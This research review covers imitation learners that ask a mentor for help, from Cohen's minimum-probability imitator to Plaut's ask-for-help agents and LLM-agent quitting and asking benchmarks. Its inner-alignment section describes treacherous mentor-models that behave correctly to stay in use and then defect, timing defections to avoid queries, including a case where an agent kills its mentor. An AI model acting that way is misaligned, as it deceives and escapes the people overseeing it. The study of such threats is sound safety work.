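If an agent chose heads only as often as the mentor does, her coin would still look fair. To match her, the agent has to learn how she chooses while its own choices are already affecting what happens, in a world that never restarts. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, by Cohen and colleagues, describes an imitator designed for this problem, which has no reward to pursue. It keeps a set of hypotheses about the mentor, acts on its own only to the extent that the plausible ones agree, and leaves the remaining decisions to her.

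### Taking the lowest probability

Each hypothesis is a *mentor-model*, which gives the probability of every action after any history. The agent updates the models' weights only when it sees the mentor act, because its own actions provide no evidence about her.

Before each step, the agent ranks the models by weight and tests each one. A model passes if its weight is at least a small fraction α of the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. Suppose four models have weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01, and α is 0.05. The third model passes because 0.09 is about 9% of 0.99. The fourth fails because it has only 1% of the total, so the agent ignores it unless its weight later rises enough to pass.

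The agent then gives each action the lowest probability that any passing model assigns to it. In this example, three models have passed and there are two possible actions.

| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Model 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Model 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Lowest | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The agent takes A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.1. With the remaining probability of 0.6, it asks the mentor to choose. If her choices push model 3 below the threshold, the lowest probabilities for A and B become 0.8 and 0.1, and the agent asks only 10% of the time. The mentor's unpredictability alone does not trigger queries. If all the passing models give A and B a probability of 0.5 each, the agent takes each with probability 0.5 and never asks.

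As long as the correct model of the mentor passes the test, the lowest probability that any passing model assigns to an action can't be higher than the mentor's own. The agent is therefore never more likely to take an action by itself than she would be. Queries can raise the total probability above hers. If model 1 is correct, the mentor takes B 10% of the time. The agent takes B by itself with probability 0.1. It queries her with probability 0.6, and she takes B in a tenth of those queries, which adds 0.06 for a total of 0.16. In general, if the agent queries with probability θ, any action is at most 1 + θ times as likely as it would be with the mentor in charge.

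Kosoy's agent also delegates when its hypotheses disagree, but her theorem assumes the mentor never takes a ruinous action. This imitator can have a mentor who takes a ruinous action once in a billion steps, because it aims only to keep such actions about as rare as the mentor does.

### Four guarantees

Cohen and colleagues assume realizability, so the mentor's true policy is one of the models. Let *w* be its prior weight, |A| the number of actions and θ*ₜ* the probability of a query at step *t*. The first theorem limits the queries:

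E[Σ θ*ₜ*³] ≤ S, where S = |A| × (24/*w* + 12)/α³.

The sum covers infinitely many steps, so the query probability must shrink towards zero, but the agent may still query the mentor infinitely often. If θ*ₜ* were 1/√*t*, for example, the cubes would add up to only about 2.6, but the agent would make about 2,000 queries in its first million steps.

The cube arises because the agent learns about the mentor only when it asks. Bayesian theory limits the total *squared* disagreement among the top models on the data the agent sees. The probability that the agent sees the mentor act is θ, which adds a third factor of θ in the proof.

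The second theorem is that, with probability at least 1 − α/*w*, the true model passes the test at every step. This follows from the share-price argument that Cohen and Hutter used for their pessimistic agent. If *w* = 0.001 and α = 0.00001, the true model passes every test with probability at least 99%.

The third theorem is that, in those runs, the imitator's own action probabilities converge to the mentor's. When the true model passes, the imitator's probabilities fall short of hers by a total of exactly θ, the query probability, so they approach hers as θ goes to zero.

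Even if the imitator converges to the mentor's behavior, one early error can send a run somewhere the mentor would never have gone. The fourth theorem therefore compares whole histories, assuming that the world reacts to actions and not to who took them. Over *t* steps, KL(imitator‖mentor), the stricter order of the KL divergence, grows no faster than *t*^(2/3), so the average per step tends to zero. A Bayesian imitator that averages its models has no such guarantee, because the average gives some probability to an action if any model does. Taking the minimum instead removes that probability and assigns it to querying the mentor. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues later proposed an imitator of this kind as the base policy for a reward-seeking agent.

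### Harm with no upper limit

Earlier theory on imitation usually gives each step a penalty between 0 and 1 and limits the total. By that measure, raising the probability of a disaster from 1% to 2% is as bad as raising it from one in a billion to 1%. Cohen and colleagues argue that the second change is much worse, because people tolerate bad events with a one-in-ten chance of happening but keep the chance of devastating ones well below 1%. In a world that people largely run, an event's rarity is therefore some evidence of how bad it would be. If the mentor would *never* do something, there may be no limit to how good her reason is.

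Their last theorem accordingly limits the probability of any event, without anyone having to say which events are bad. Suppose that an event would happen within *t* steps with probability *p* if the mentor were in charge throughout. With the imitator in charge, the probability that the event happens and the true model always passes is at most

*t*²S / [ln X − 3 ln ln(1 + X^(1/3))]³, where X = *t*²S/(27*p*).

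The bound approaches zero as *p* does, but extremely slowly. It shrinks with the cube of a logarithm (hence the term "polylogarithmic"), so once *p* is tiny, squaring it divides the bound by only about eight.

With two actions, a prior weight of 1/2 on the true mentor and α = 0.005, conditions are far more favourable than in any real task. Even then, for a run of 100 steps, the theorem guarantees that the chance of a disaster is below 1% only if the mentor's own chance of causing it is less than about 10^(−42,800).

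A cruder argument gives a much stronger guarantee here. Since θ is at most 1, the imitator can at most double an action's probability at each step, so over 100 steps it can multiply the probability of any event by at most 2¹⁰⁰. The probability of a disaster then stays below 1% if the mentor's chance of causing it is less than about 8 × 10⁻³³. In this example, the theorem gives the stronger guarantee only once a run reaches nearly 300 billion steps.

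The weakness comes from the limit on queries, which holds only on average. The proof has to allow for the possibility that the rare runs that end in disaster are also the ones in which the agent keeps querying the mentor for an unusually long time. If the mentor has no chance of causing an event, both arguments give that event a probability of exactly zero, as long as the true model passes.

### Half a million travel agents

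Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on the example of the travel agent with three fussy clients. Each recommendation has four yes-or-no features: plenty of vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities, and a setting that looks good on Instagram. For each client, the mentor includes each feature with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The imitator has to learn twelve such probabilities, so there are 3¹², or 531,441, possible mentors.

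With α = 10⁻¹⁴, no client ever left, and the imitator queried the mentor 486.75 ± 52.63 times in 32,768 steps, over 20 runs with different random seeds. That is 1.5% of steps. But a client wants a recommendation on only three steps in eight, and on the others all the models agree that there is nothing to do, so the mentor handled about 4% of the actual requests.

After 1,000 steps of one run, the passing models assigned probabilities between 11% and 44% to recommending to the second client a starred, photogenic restaurant with few vegetarian options and no unfamiliar specialities. The most probable model assigned 22%, but the imitator cautiously used the lowest figure, 11%.

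If the prior was uniform, the theorem's upper limit on the sum of cubed query probabilities is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ at these values. The sum would be only 32,768 if the agent were certain to ask at every step, so the theorem does not constrain a run of this length.

A rough calculation comes much closer to the result. If a client should get a feature one night in three, each choice by the mentor provides on average a third of a bit of evidence against "two nights in three". With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the agent discards a rival model after about 47 bits of evidence, so it needs about 140 queries per client, or 420 for all three clients. Making α ten times smaller would add only about ten queries per client but would multiply the theorem's limit by a thousand.

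Cohen and colleagues say they found only a roundabout proof and don't know whether the dependence on α can be improved. The simulation suggests that it can be for easy problems. This problem is easy in that every wrong model is wrong about some client's tastes, so it loses weight steadily as that client's requests come in. A model that matched the mentor for a million steps and then differed once would lose no weight until the step where the difference mattered.

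### How small should α be?

The designers should set α a few orders of magnitude below *w*, but they can't know *w* without knowing which model is the true one. The agent may discard the true model of the mentor if α is too large, and will keep asking the mentor for help for longer if α is too small. Cohen and colleagues have no general advice on estimating *w*, which depends entirely on the prior.

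If α is a fixed fraction of *w*, the limit on queries grows with the fourth power of 1/*w*. If each extra bit of description halves a model's weight, a mentor who takes 1,000 bits to describe has a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹, and the limit exceeds 10^(1,200). No one would expect to describe a person's behaviour in 1,000 bits, which is about one sentence of text.

Letting the mentor act alone at first, as Cohen and Hutter suggested for the pessimistic agent, could help a great deal. If half of the weight at each step is on models that confidently predict the wrong action, the true model's weight doubles every time, so 1,000 steps make up for a 1,000-bit disadvantage in prior weight. The method helps much less if there are many models that each differ from the mentor at a single step, because observation then removes them one by one and the true model gains almost no weight from each removal.

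### When the true mentor is not among the models

Realizability is harder to defend when the mentor is a person than when it is a toy travel agent. Cohen and colleagues suggest using an enormous class of models, made up of every program that computes a policy in time proportional to the length of the history. The imitator can also be a bigger program than the mentor it models, so it doesn't have to model a world containing itself. But Cohen and colleagues concede that the assumption is infeasible in many settings, since any computational model will differ somewhat from the real person.

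A modest mismatch between the models and the mentor can leave the agent permanently wrong. Suppose the travel agent picks a starred restaurant for one client on half of all nights, but the models allow only probabilities of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The first night without a star rules out 1. After that, each starred night doubles the odds of 2/3 against 1/3, and each other night halves them. The odds follow a random walk until one of the two models drops below the threshold, which takes about 2,200 queries on average with α = 10⁻¹⁴. The agent is then left with one wrong model and no other model to disagree with it, so it stops asking the mentor and never discovers the error.

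If the surviving model gives a 2/3 chance of a starred restaurant each night, the probabilities of events over many nights change too. The chance of 70 or more starred restaurants in 100 nights is about 4 in 100,000 with the mentor in charge, but more than one in four with the imitator. Cohen and colleagues think it plausible that if the best available model makes a bad event unlikely, the imitator will too. That may be right, but it doesn't apply here because the surviving model makes the event quite likely.

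A finer grid of probabilities would shrink the error without removing it. If the closest model has 0.505 where the mentor has 0.5, the KL divergence is only about 0.00005 nats per recommendation, but it adds up to one nat after 20,000 of them. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi and Block, 2025) proves a similar result for ordinary behaviour cloning. When the true mentor is not in the class, the clone can be worse than the best available model by a factor that grows with the length of the run. A more robust version keeps the factor roughly proportional to length, and no method that scores predictions one step at a time can do better. In principle the data are sufficient to achieve a constant factor, but doing so takes a different kind of computation, and more of it.

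Theorists increasingly want to drop the assumption. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) treats it as impractical. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) still relies on an approximate form of it, but lists removing it as an open problem. The paper cites recent work that removes the assumption for a single agent learning from recordings.

*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) studies learners that can represent how much reward the mentor would go on to earn after each action in each situation, but not necessarily her policy. This is enough if the learner can query the mentor, but not if it has only recordings, unless they cover more situations than usual. The still weaker assumption that the learner can represent the reward function is not enough even with queries, because the learner still has to see the rare states in which the decisions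 matter. An agent trying to avoid catastrophes can hardly count on having seen those states. Plaut and colleagues rely on local generalization instead.

### Who acts, and what it costs

The theorems about whole histories require what Cohen and colleagues call *fairness*, which means that neither the world nor the mentor reacts to the record of which actions came from the agent and which from the mentor.

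This condition fails if a client leaves on discovering that a machine chose the restaurant, even if the mentor would have chosen the same one. It fails too if the mentor loses her feel for the clients because she now handles 4% of their requests, or grows careless after answering hundreds in a row. Fairness also doesn't account for the time a query takes, which is acceptable for a restaurant recommendation but too long for a car entering a bend.

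The imitator is also hard to compute. It is computable if its models are linear-time programs, but any of the roughly 10³⁰¹ strings of 1,000 bits might be such a program. Because the features in the simulation are independent, 36 numbers are enough to track the weights of all 531,441 models, but nobody has a comparable shortcut for modeling people.

### A formal solution to inner alignment?

Engineers train a program to predict well by searching through a huge number of candidates. The search might settle on one that has its own goal, predicts correctly to stay in use, and then makes a false prediction when this would serve the goal. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, coined the term *inner alignment* for the problem of preventing this. Cohen announced the imitation result in February 2021 in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for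 alignment research (michaelcohen, 2021).

A treacherous program in the imitator would be one of its models of the mentor. Suppose this model gives the correct probabilities for years and then starts predicting a disastrous action. If the true model is still among those the agent compares, the two will disagree, so the agent will ask the mentor, whose answer will count against the treacherous model.

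Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* that this could take far too many queries. His example has *N* models, one of them correct, and *N* dangerous decisions. At one unknown decision, all the wrong models predict the same catastrophic action and only the correct one disagrees. At each of the other decisions, a different wrong model is the only one that disagrees. Exactly one model disagrees every time, so the agent always has to query the mentor. The number of queries then grows like 1/*w*, and Christiano thought *w* was probably below 2 to the power of −10¹⁴.

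Cohen agreed, and said his own bound was even worse. But he expected most wrong models to be wrong about ordinary things from the start, so early observations would remove many of them at once. The number of later queries would depend on how much weight treacherous models had relative to the true one. He guessed that this ratio was low, because a treacherous program has to compute both what the mentor would do and when to depart from it, which should make it longer.

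Christiano replied that a part of a program is not always simpler than the whole, since a short program can generate a longer one and run it. With models a trillion bits long, it would not be surprising if the correct one needed 100 bits more than a treacherous one, and that difference could mean 2¹⁰⁰ queries.

They also disagreed about when treacherous models would act. Cohen expected many of them to act at the same few important moments, so that one query would expose them all. Christiano answered that a competent one would avoid any moment when a query was likely. Hubinger thought the models might coordinate. Cohen doubted it, because a model that sacrificed itself to use up the mentor's time would gain nothing. Christiano's position looks stronger, because much of the theorem's appeal is that it makes no assumption about how the wrong models behave, and Cohen's reply requires such an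 assumption. Cohen thought it might be hard to formalize his reply without adding it as an assumption.

Kosoy sketched a way to reduce the number of queries when there are two actions and the mentor never acts at random. The sketch assumes that treacherous models have a total prior weight of at most ε and that the true model has a prior weight of at least δ. The agent acts when the models favouring one action outweigh the others by more than ε, or when no surviving model favours the other action. Otherwise it asks the mentor. Each early query removes about half of the surviving weight, and each later one removes at least one model, so the total number of queries is roughly log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.00001, that is about 110. Christiano accepted the argument for this case but thought that ε/δ might be 2¹⁰⁰ or more.

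#### Ten billion candidates

Koen Holtman constructed a case in which the agent kills its mentor. The agent has ten billion models of her with equal weight. They all predict her actions correctly until killing her becomes possible, and then all but the true one predict the killing. With α = 10⁻⁴, only 10,000 models can pass the test, so the true one has a one-in-a-million chance of being among them. Without it, the passing models all agree on the killing, so the agent kills her without asking. The models then disagree about what to do next, and the agent tries to ask her, but she is dead.

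Cohen's answer was to make α smaller. With α below 10⁻¹⁰, all ten billion models pass, and the true one blocks the killing. Holtman accepted this as a solution under those conditions. In Holtman's case, whether the agent kills depends entirely on whether α meets the theorem's safety condition of being well below *w*.

#### Neural networks instead of Bayes

Hubinger at first objected that the paper assumed the problem away by making the learner a perfect Bayesian. He withdrew the objection after Rohin Shah explained that the Bayesian updating stood for the training process, which could still select a treacherous model. But he maintained that most of the danger lies in the ways real training departs from Bayes' rule. Ordinary neural network training finds one model that performs well, probably the easiest to find, and doesn't keep other models to check it against.

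Kosoy suggested training many networks from different starting points and asking the mentor when they disagree. Hubinger replied that networks trained in the same way tend to behave alike. Vlad Mikulik similarly said that the networks might share odd errors and that possibly none of them would resemble the mentor, though he still thought an ensemble safer than a single network. Cohen agreed about the shared errors and said he claimed a solution only for idealized Bayesian reasoning, a much narrower claim than the title of his post suggests.

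Adam Shimi argued that an imitator can't do much better than its mentor, so developers with a more capable alternative would have a strong incentive to abandon it. One proposed remedy is to let the mentor work with copies of the imitator, imitate the result, and repeat. Cohen thought his bounds could be chained across these rounds but would grow with each one. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, later answered broader arguments that advanced imitators are dangerous.

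### Sampling where several models agree

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives a practical relative of the minimum rule. It starts from several existing models, of which at least *s* are safe, though nobody knows which. The method picks a model at random and draws an answer from it. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the *s* lowest probabilities that the models give that answer, divided by the average over all the models. If it accepts nothing in *R* rounds, it abstains.

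With *s* = 1 and a single round, this is the imitator's rule, except that it abstains where the imitator would query the mentor. Applied to the three models in the table above, it returns A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.1, and abstains with probability 0.6. With *s* = 2, it abstains with probability 0.3.

The chance of an unsafe answer is at most *R* times the average chance for the *s* safest models, under any definition of "unsafe". The method only needs to sample answers and compute their probabilities, which language models allow. It doesn't need a prior or a model of a true mentor, and it assumes that enough of the models are safe instead of assuming realizability.

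Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a made-up credit card number in every picture. Choosing a source at random would reveal the number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned such a picture, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. The test was easy because the two honest sources were the same image model and so agreed perfectly. With only 30 prompts, the true failure rate could also be as high as 12%.

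Separately trained language models may agree far less. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless models can overlap very little, and that the overlap may shrink exponentially as answers get longer. If so, the method would nearly always abstain. Risk also accumulates over many answers. If the safe models fail once in a million answers and *R* is 4, the guarantee still allows about a one-in-three chance of at least one failure in 100,000 answers. The guarantee applies to each answer separately, so it doesn't cover harmful sequences such as the run of starred restaurants that loses a client.

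These models also learn nothing when the method abstains, so they will disagree about the same prompt the next time. The imitator's models, by contrast, come to agree because the mentor settles their disagreements. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a version that always answers. When every round fails, it returns one of the rejected answers that has relatively strong support among the models. The safety proof assumes a large number of rounds, so that this fallback rarely runs. If the models barely overlap, the fallback would run often, in the cases where the original method would have abstained.

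## A learner that asks for help in unfamiliar situations

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues describe an agent that asks for help when its current situation is too far from every situation in which it has seen the mentor take the action it is about to take. Unlike a Bayesian agent, it doesn't use priors or posteriors.

At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts alone or asks the mentor what she would do and does that. Each action's payoff is the probability of getting through that step without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of getting through the whole run without one. Regret is the mentor's chance minus the agent's, so if she would survive 99% of runs and the agent survives 97%, its regret is 0.02.

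The agent never sees a payoff, just as a driver who overtakes on a blind bend without crashing doesn't learn whether his chance of a crash was one in ten or one in a million. The agent therefore learns only from the mentor's answers, and would behave the same way whatever the payoffs were.

### Borrowing an answer from a similar case

The theory depends on local generalization. Write *p*(*x*, *a*) for the payoff of action *a* in situation *x*, and *m*(*x*) for the mentor's action there. The assumption is that some constant *L* satisfies

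|*p*(*x*, *m*(*x*)) − *p*(*x*, *m*(*x*′))| ≤ *L* × (distance from *x* to *x*′)

for every pair of situations. The first payoff is for doing what the mentor would do here, and the second is for copying what she did in the other situation. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on X-rays. Suppose the agent has seen the mentor leave a 3 mm spot alone and now has to deal with one of 3.1 mm. If *L* is 0.05 per millimetre, copying her decision lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.005.

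If the risk of cancer jumps just above 3 mm, the assumption fails for any moderate *L*. Plaut and colleagues answer that a better description of the situation would place the two spots far apart. The agent needs only a way to measure how far a situation is from the nearest stored case, not the description itself. This answer preserves the theorem but leaves the engineer with a problem, because the distance measure has to reflect the jump. Someone who knew where all such jumps were would already have much of the list of catastrophes that nobody can write.

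Some assumption of this kind is necessary. If any departure from the mentor's action were immediately fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut and colleagues prove that no agent can do so while asking for help on a vanishing share of steps, even when the mentor's policy comes from a simple class.

### A perfect mentor and near-certain disaster

Local generalization is not enough either. Plaut and colleagues prove that for any agent whose share of queries shrinks to zero as runs get longer, there are worlds in which its regret approaches 1, meaning the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe while the mentor is certain to avoid one. This holds even if the agent knows *L* and the whole sequence of situations in advance.

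The proof places the situations on a line from 0 to 1 and cuts it into equal sections. In each section, a coin toss determines which of two actions is perfectly safe. The other action is safe at both ends of the section and most dangerous in the middle, with the danger rising as steeply as *L* allows. Since both actions are safe where two sections meet, the agent can't use the right answer in one section to infer the right answer in the next, and it has to guess in any section where it hasn't asked for help.

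In a run of a million steps, with 1,000 queries, 10,000 sections and *L* = 1, at least 9,000 sections get no query, so the agent chooses the wrong action on about 450,000 steps. Each of these errors has an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000, but together they leave the agent about a 1 in 77,000 chance of finishing the run without a catastrophe.

This works only with the right number of sections. If there were only 1,000, the agent could ask once in each. If there were a million, they would be so narrow that *L* would limit each error to a tiny reduction in the chance of survival, and an agent that was wrong at every step would still have at least about a 61% chance of surviving.

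### Limiting the mistakes and their cost

This proof uses an unusual mentor whose policy switches between actions thousands of times in no learnable pattern. To exclude such mentors, Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and that the class is simple in one of two senses.

The *VC dimension* of a class of policies is the size of the largest set of situations for which every possible pattern of answers is matched by some policy in the class. Consider rules of the form "brake if the car ahead is closer than some limit". For any single distance, some of these rules brake and some don't. But no rule brakes at the larger of two distances without also braking at the smaller, so the VC dimension is 1.

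The *Littlestone dimension* is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible learner by choosing each situation based on what has happened so far. It is infinite for the braking rules, because the opponent can always pick a distance between the longest at which the mentor has braked and the shortest at which she hasn't, and the learner has to guess. The theorem requires a finite Littlestone dimension if the opponent may choose any situation. A finite VC dimension is enough if the opponent can only choose a fairly spread-out probability distribution from which the situation is drawn at random.

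The agent starts with a finite set of equally weighted policies that approximates the class. It queries the mentor at random times and lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently from her. This is a version of Hedge, a standard learning algorithm. At each step, the agent draws a policy according to the weights. If the mentor took the action this policy recommends in a stored situation within a set distance of the current one, the agent takes it too. Otherwise, it asks her and stores the answer. For example, if the policy recommends accelerating but the mentor braked in every nearby stored situation, the agent asks.

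Hedge limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits how much risk each mistake adds. For example, if the agent makes 50 mistakes and each adds at most 0.0001 to the risk, the total added risk is at most 0.005. Without the distance check, the agent could make all 50 mistakes at the edges of cliffs. If it used only the distance check, it could add 0.0001 to the risk on every one of a million steps. The limit on the total would then be 100, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

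In one dimension, a different algorithm from Plaut and colleagues works even against the opponent who defeats ordinary learners at the braking problem. It cuts the line into short intervals, asks the mentor once in each, and halves any interval that gets heavy use. The opponent can keep forcing mistakes, but only closer and closer to the mentor's braking limit, where they do less and less harm. For a million steps on a line of length 1 with *L* = 1, one setting of the algorithm guarantees a regret of at most 0.004 with at most about 158,000 queries.

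### How the number of dimensions spoils the guarantee

Most situations take more than one number to describe. If they take *n* numbers and the run lasts *T* steps, the Hedge algorithm's regret shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)) and its queries grow like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), apart from constants and logarithms. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues obtain T^(−1/(2n+2)) and T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which means fewer queries and slightly more regret. For a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, the rates give these figures:

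| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Earlier regret | Earlier queries | Later regret | Later queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 0.03 | 32,000 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 373,000 | 0.18 | 178,000 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 720,000 | 0.53 | 534,000 |

With ten numbers, the agent asks for help on more than half of all steps and may still be about 50 percentage points more likely than the mentor to cause a catastrophe. At the earlier rate, the regret would take 10⁴² steps to fall to 0.01.

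The agent needs a stored case near every situation it might meet, which is difficult when situations vary in many dimensions. About 1,000 cases spaced 0.001 apart will cover a line of length 1, but covering a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 at the same spacing takes about 10³⁰. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent recorded data to start with, so that the mentor would not have to cover the whole space with her answers. This could help a great deal with ordinary situations but would help less with rare ones, since the recordings would contain few of them.

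The constants also matter. In one dimension, with *L* = 1 and a Littlestone dimension of 5, the earlier proof allows around 13,000 mistakes in a million steps, each adding at most 0.0001 to the regret. The bound on regret is then about 1.3 instead of 0.01, which is uninformative because regret can never exceed 1.

The later paper gets a much better result here with a different learner. A learner that sees the mentor's answer after every guess can limit its mistakes to the Littlestone dimension, which is 5 here. Plaut and colleagues prove that if it sees only a random tenth of the answers, the expected number of mistakes is at most ten times as large. That gives at most 50 expected mistakes and 0.005 added risk. The learner makes 100,000 random queries and perhaps 20,000 more about unfamiliar situations.

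### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

So far the agent's only task has been to survive. *Safe Learning* gives it rewards between 0 and 1 in a world where its actions determine what happens next, some moves are irreversible and there are no resets. Plaut and colleagues define regret here as the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, when both start from the same point and each follows its own path. In Heaven or Hell, an agent that picks the wrong door has a regret of almost *T*, however well it acts afterward.

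The proof is a chain of three reductions, each of which turns a guarantee for one problem into a guarantee for a harder one. It starts with a learner that sees every answer and whose mistakes aren't dangerous. The first reduction hides most of the answers, as in the calculation above. The second makes mistakes dangerous and adds the distance check. The third adds rewards and lasting consequences, without changing the algorithm. If the agent's added risk of catastrophe is at most *R* for every choice of payoffs, its regret in reward is at most (*T* + 1)*R*. With *R* = 0.005 and a million steps, the agent loses at most about 5,000 out of a possible million in reward.

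The agent can't see the payoffs, so its guarantee has to hold for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. Take any set of states, such as those in which the car is on the motorway. Under one such function, *failing* to reach those states could be the catastrophe, so the agent must be nearly as likely as the mentor to reach the motorway. A car that never leaves the garage avoids crashes and earns nothing, but it would violate this guarantee.

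The agent therefore ends up in roughly the states the mentor would have reached. Plaut and colleagues divide its lost reward into two parts. It loses at most *TR* by reaching worse states than the mentor would, and at most *R* by acting worse than she would in the states it reaches.

"High reward" in this theorem means the mentor's reward. The agent imitates the mentor, with a good rule for when to ask her for help, and never uses any rewards it might observe. The proof gives no reason to expect that it will outperform her, whereas Kosoy's delegative agent can outperform its mentor.

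Lasting consequences also require a stronger local generalization assumption. Copying the mentor's action from a nearby state must lead to almost the same *distribution of next states* as the mentor's action in the current state, even if the difference would be harmless. Suppose a driver passes an obstacle on the left if it is slightly to the right of centre, and on the right otherwise. Both choices are safe, but they lead from nearly identical states to different places. The assumption fails unless the distance measure places those two states far apart, or the world is random enough that both choices lead to similar distributions of next states.

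### What the mentor has to be like

All these guarantees are relative to the mentor. They limit how quickly the agent becomes more dangerous than she is, but if her own small risks add up to a likely catastrophe over a long run, an agent with almost no regret will do about as badly.

The mentor also has to be consistent. In both papers, her policy picks one action for each situation, so the travel agent who varies her recommendations does not qualify. If her choice depends on what happened last week, the description of the present situation has to include those events, which adds dimensions and makes the rates worse. Plaut and colleagues also assume that the learner observes the situation completely, so the mentor can't act on anything the learner can't see.

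The agent needs no hypotheses about how the world works, but it must know a class of policies that contains the mentor's, which is another form of realizability. Dropping Bayes' rule still leaves a lot of computation. In the one-dimensional example with a VC dimension of 5, the bound on the number of policy weights the earlier algorithm must track is about 10²⁸. Plaut and colleagues say their own algorithm is not ready for practical use.

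The agent also takes up the mentor's time. In this theory, it can ask her for help at any step and gets her answer before it acts. The agent sets the rate of random queries at the start, so they don't become less frequent during a run of fixed length. If each step takes a second, a million steps last about eleven and a half days. With 100,000 random queries, the mentor answers one every ten seconds on average, day and night. The agent "becomes self-sufficient" only in the sense that it queries the mentor on a smaller share of steps in longer runs.

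Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that a mentor may not always be available and suggest that an agent could also learn caution from bad experiences that fall short of catastrophe, as people do after food poisoning. Their model doesn't cover this. They also point out that the distance check amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody knows how to build. Members of the same research group have tested imperfect detectors.

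### Asking after the mistake

CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs and jumps towards a coin. During training the coin is always at the far right, so agents learn to go right rather than to get the coin. When the coin is somewhere else, they jump over it and carry on to the wall. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let such an agent hand individual decisions to a second agent trained on the new levels.

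Trinh and colleagues first had the agent ask for help whenever it was unsure which action to take. This helped, but the agent mostly asked when it reached the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. They then tried a program trained to flag unusual game screens, which did somewhat better. It worked especially well when it examined the agent's internal representation of the screen instead of the raw image. Even so, asking at random times worked about as well as this detector and clearly better than relying on the agent's uncertainty. They suspect this was because the random requests often came before the mistake.

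Two controllers were trained directly on the new levels to decide when to ask for help, as a test of how much better an agent could do. The one given the raw screen asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The one given only the agent's internal representation asked on 6.1% of steps when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it wasn't, and it tended to ask near ledges. This is probably because the original agent had never learned to represent the coin, since going right had always been enough.

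This is a serious problem for any distance check that relies on what the agent has learned. The agent may represent two screens that differ only in the coin's position as identical, so the check would miss the most important change in the environment. A similarity measure has to include features that made no difference in training, but training an agent only for reward does little to preserve them.

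*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 19 environments, including mazes, video games and a simulated robot arm. The agents had mastered their training tasks and had never worked with a mentor before the test. None of the 23 methods for deciding when to hand over control was best in more than three environments, and asking at random beat more sophisticated methods in several. Simple scores based on the agent's confidence in its next action significantly outperformed the detector of unusual inputs in ten environments.

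Controllers trained with access to the real test conditions did much better in ten of the 19, so there is much room for improvement. But Danesh and colleagues scored methods by average reward minus a fixed penalty per query, in games that restart. A method that asks at random could score well and still miss the one step where help was essential.

### Language models that can ask or quit

Language models start a new task with far more background knowledge than a game-playing agent, so they might recognise danger without a separate detector. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested the simplest form of caution, which is to stop. They gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks, involving systems such as bank accounts, medical records and door locks, whose instructions left out something important. Another language model scored the results from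 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness.

Telling the models that they could quit raised safety by an average of only 0.17. Telling them that they must quit if they could not rule out negative consequences, or needed more information to act safely, raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Claude 4 Sonnet's safety improved the most, from 1.01 to 2.22, and it quit 72% of the tasks. Llama 3.1 8B never quit under the stronger instruction.

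The average loss of helpfulness is small partly because it includes the open models, which mostly quit rarely and became slightly more helpful. The six proprietary models, which gained the most safety, lost about 0.10. All the tasks were also designed to be risky, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a model with these instructions would abandon a harmless one. Quitting also avoids catastrophe only when it is safe to stop partway, and a surgeon can't safely stop halfway through an operation.

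A model may also be more careful when judging an action than when carrying it out. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) had ten models judge proposed actions, such as moving a file to the trash or deleting it permanently, and then gave them similar tasks to carry out with tools. Every model stopped to ask less often when carrying out the tasks. One model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%.

Irreversibility did affect the models' judgments. They chose to go ahead 17 to 63 percentage points less often when an action could not be undone, although some of the paired examples also differed in other ways. When Pochampally gave three of the models written rules that settled each case, the models followed the rules almost perfectly. This is useful where someone can write such rules, but a mentor is meant to handle the cases that no one can write rules for.

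Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether agents notice that they lack information. They removed three to five essential facts from each of 300 programming and database tasks, or made those facts unclear. The agents could ask a simulated person, who answered only questions about those facts. With all the facts supplied, four leading models from early 2026 solved 75–89% of tasks within three attempts. When they had to work out what to ask, they solved 4–24%.

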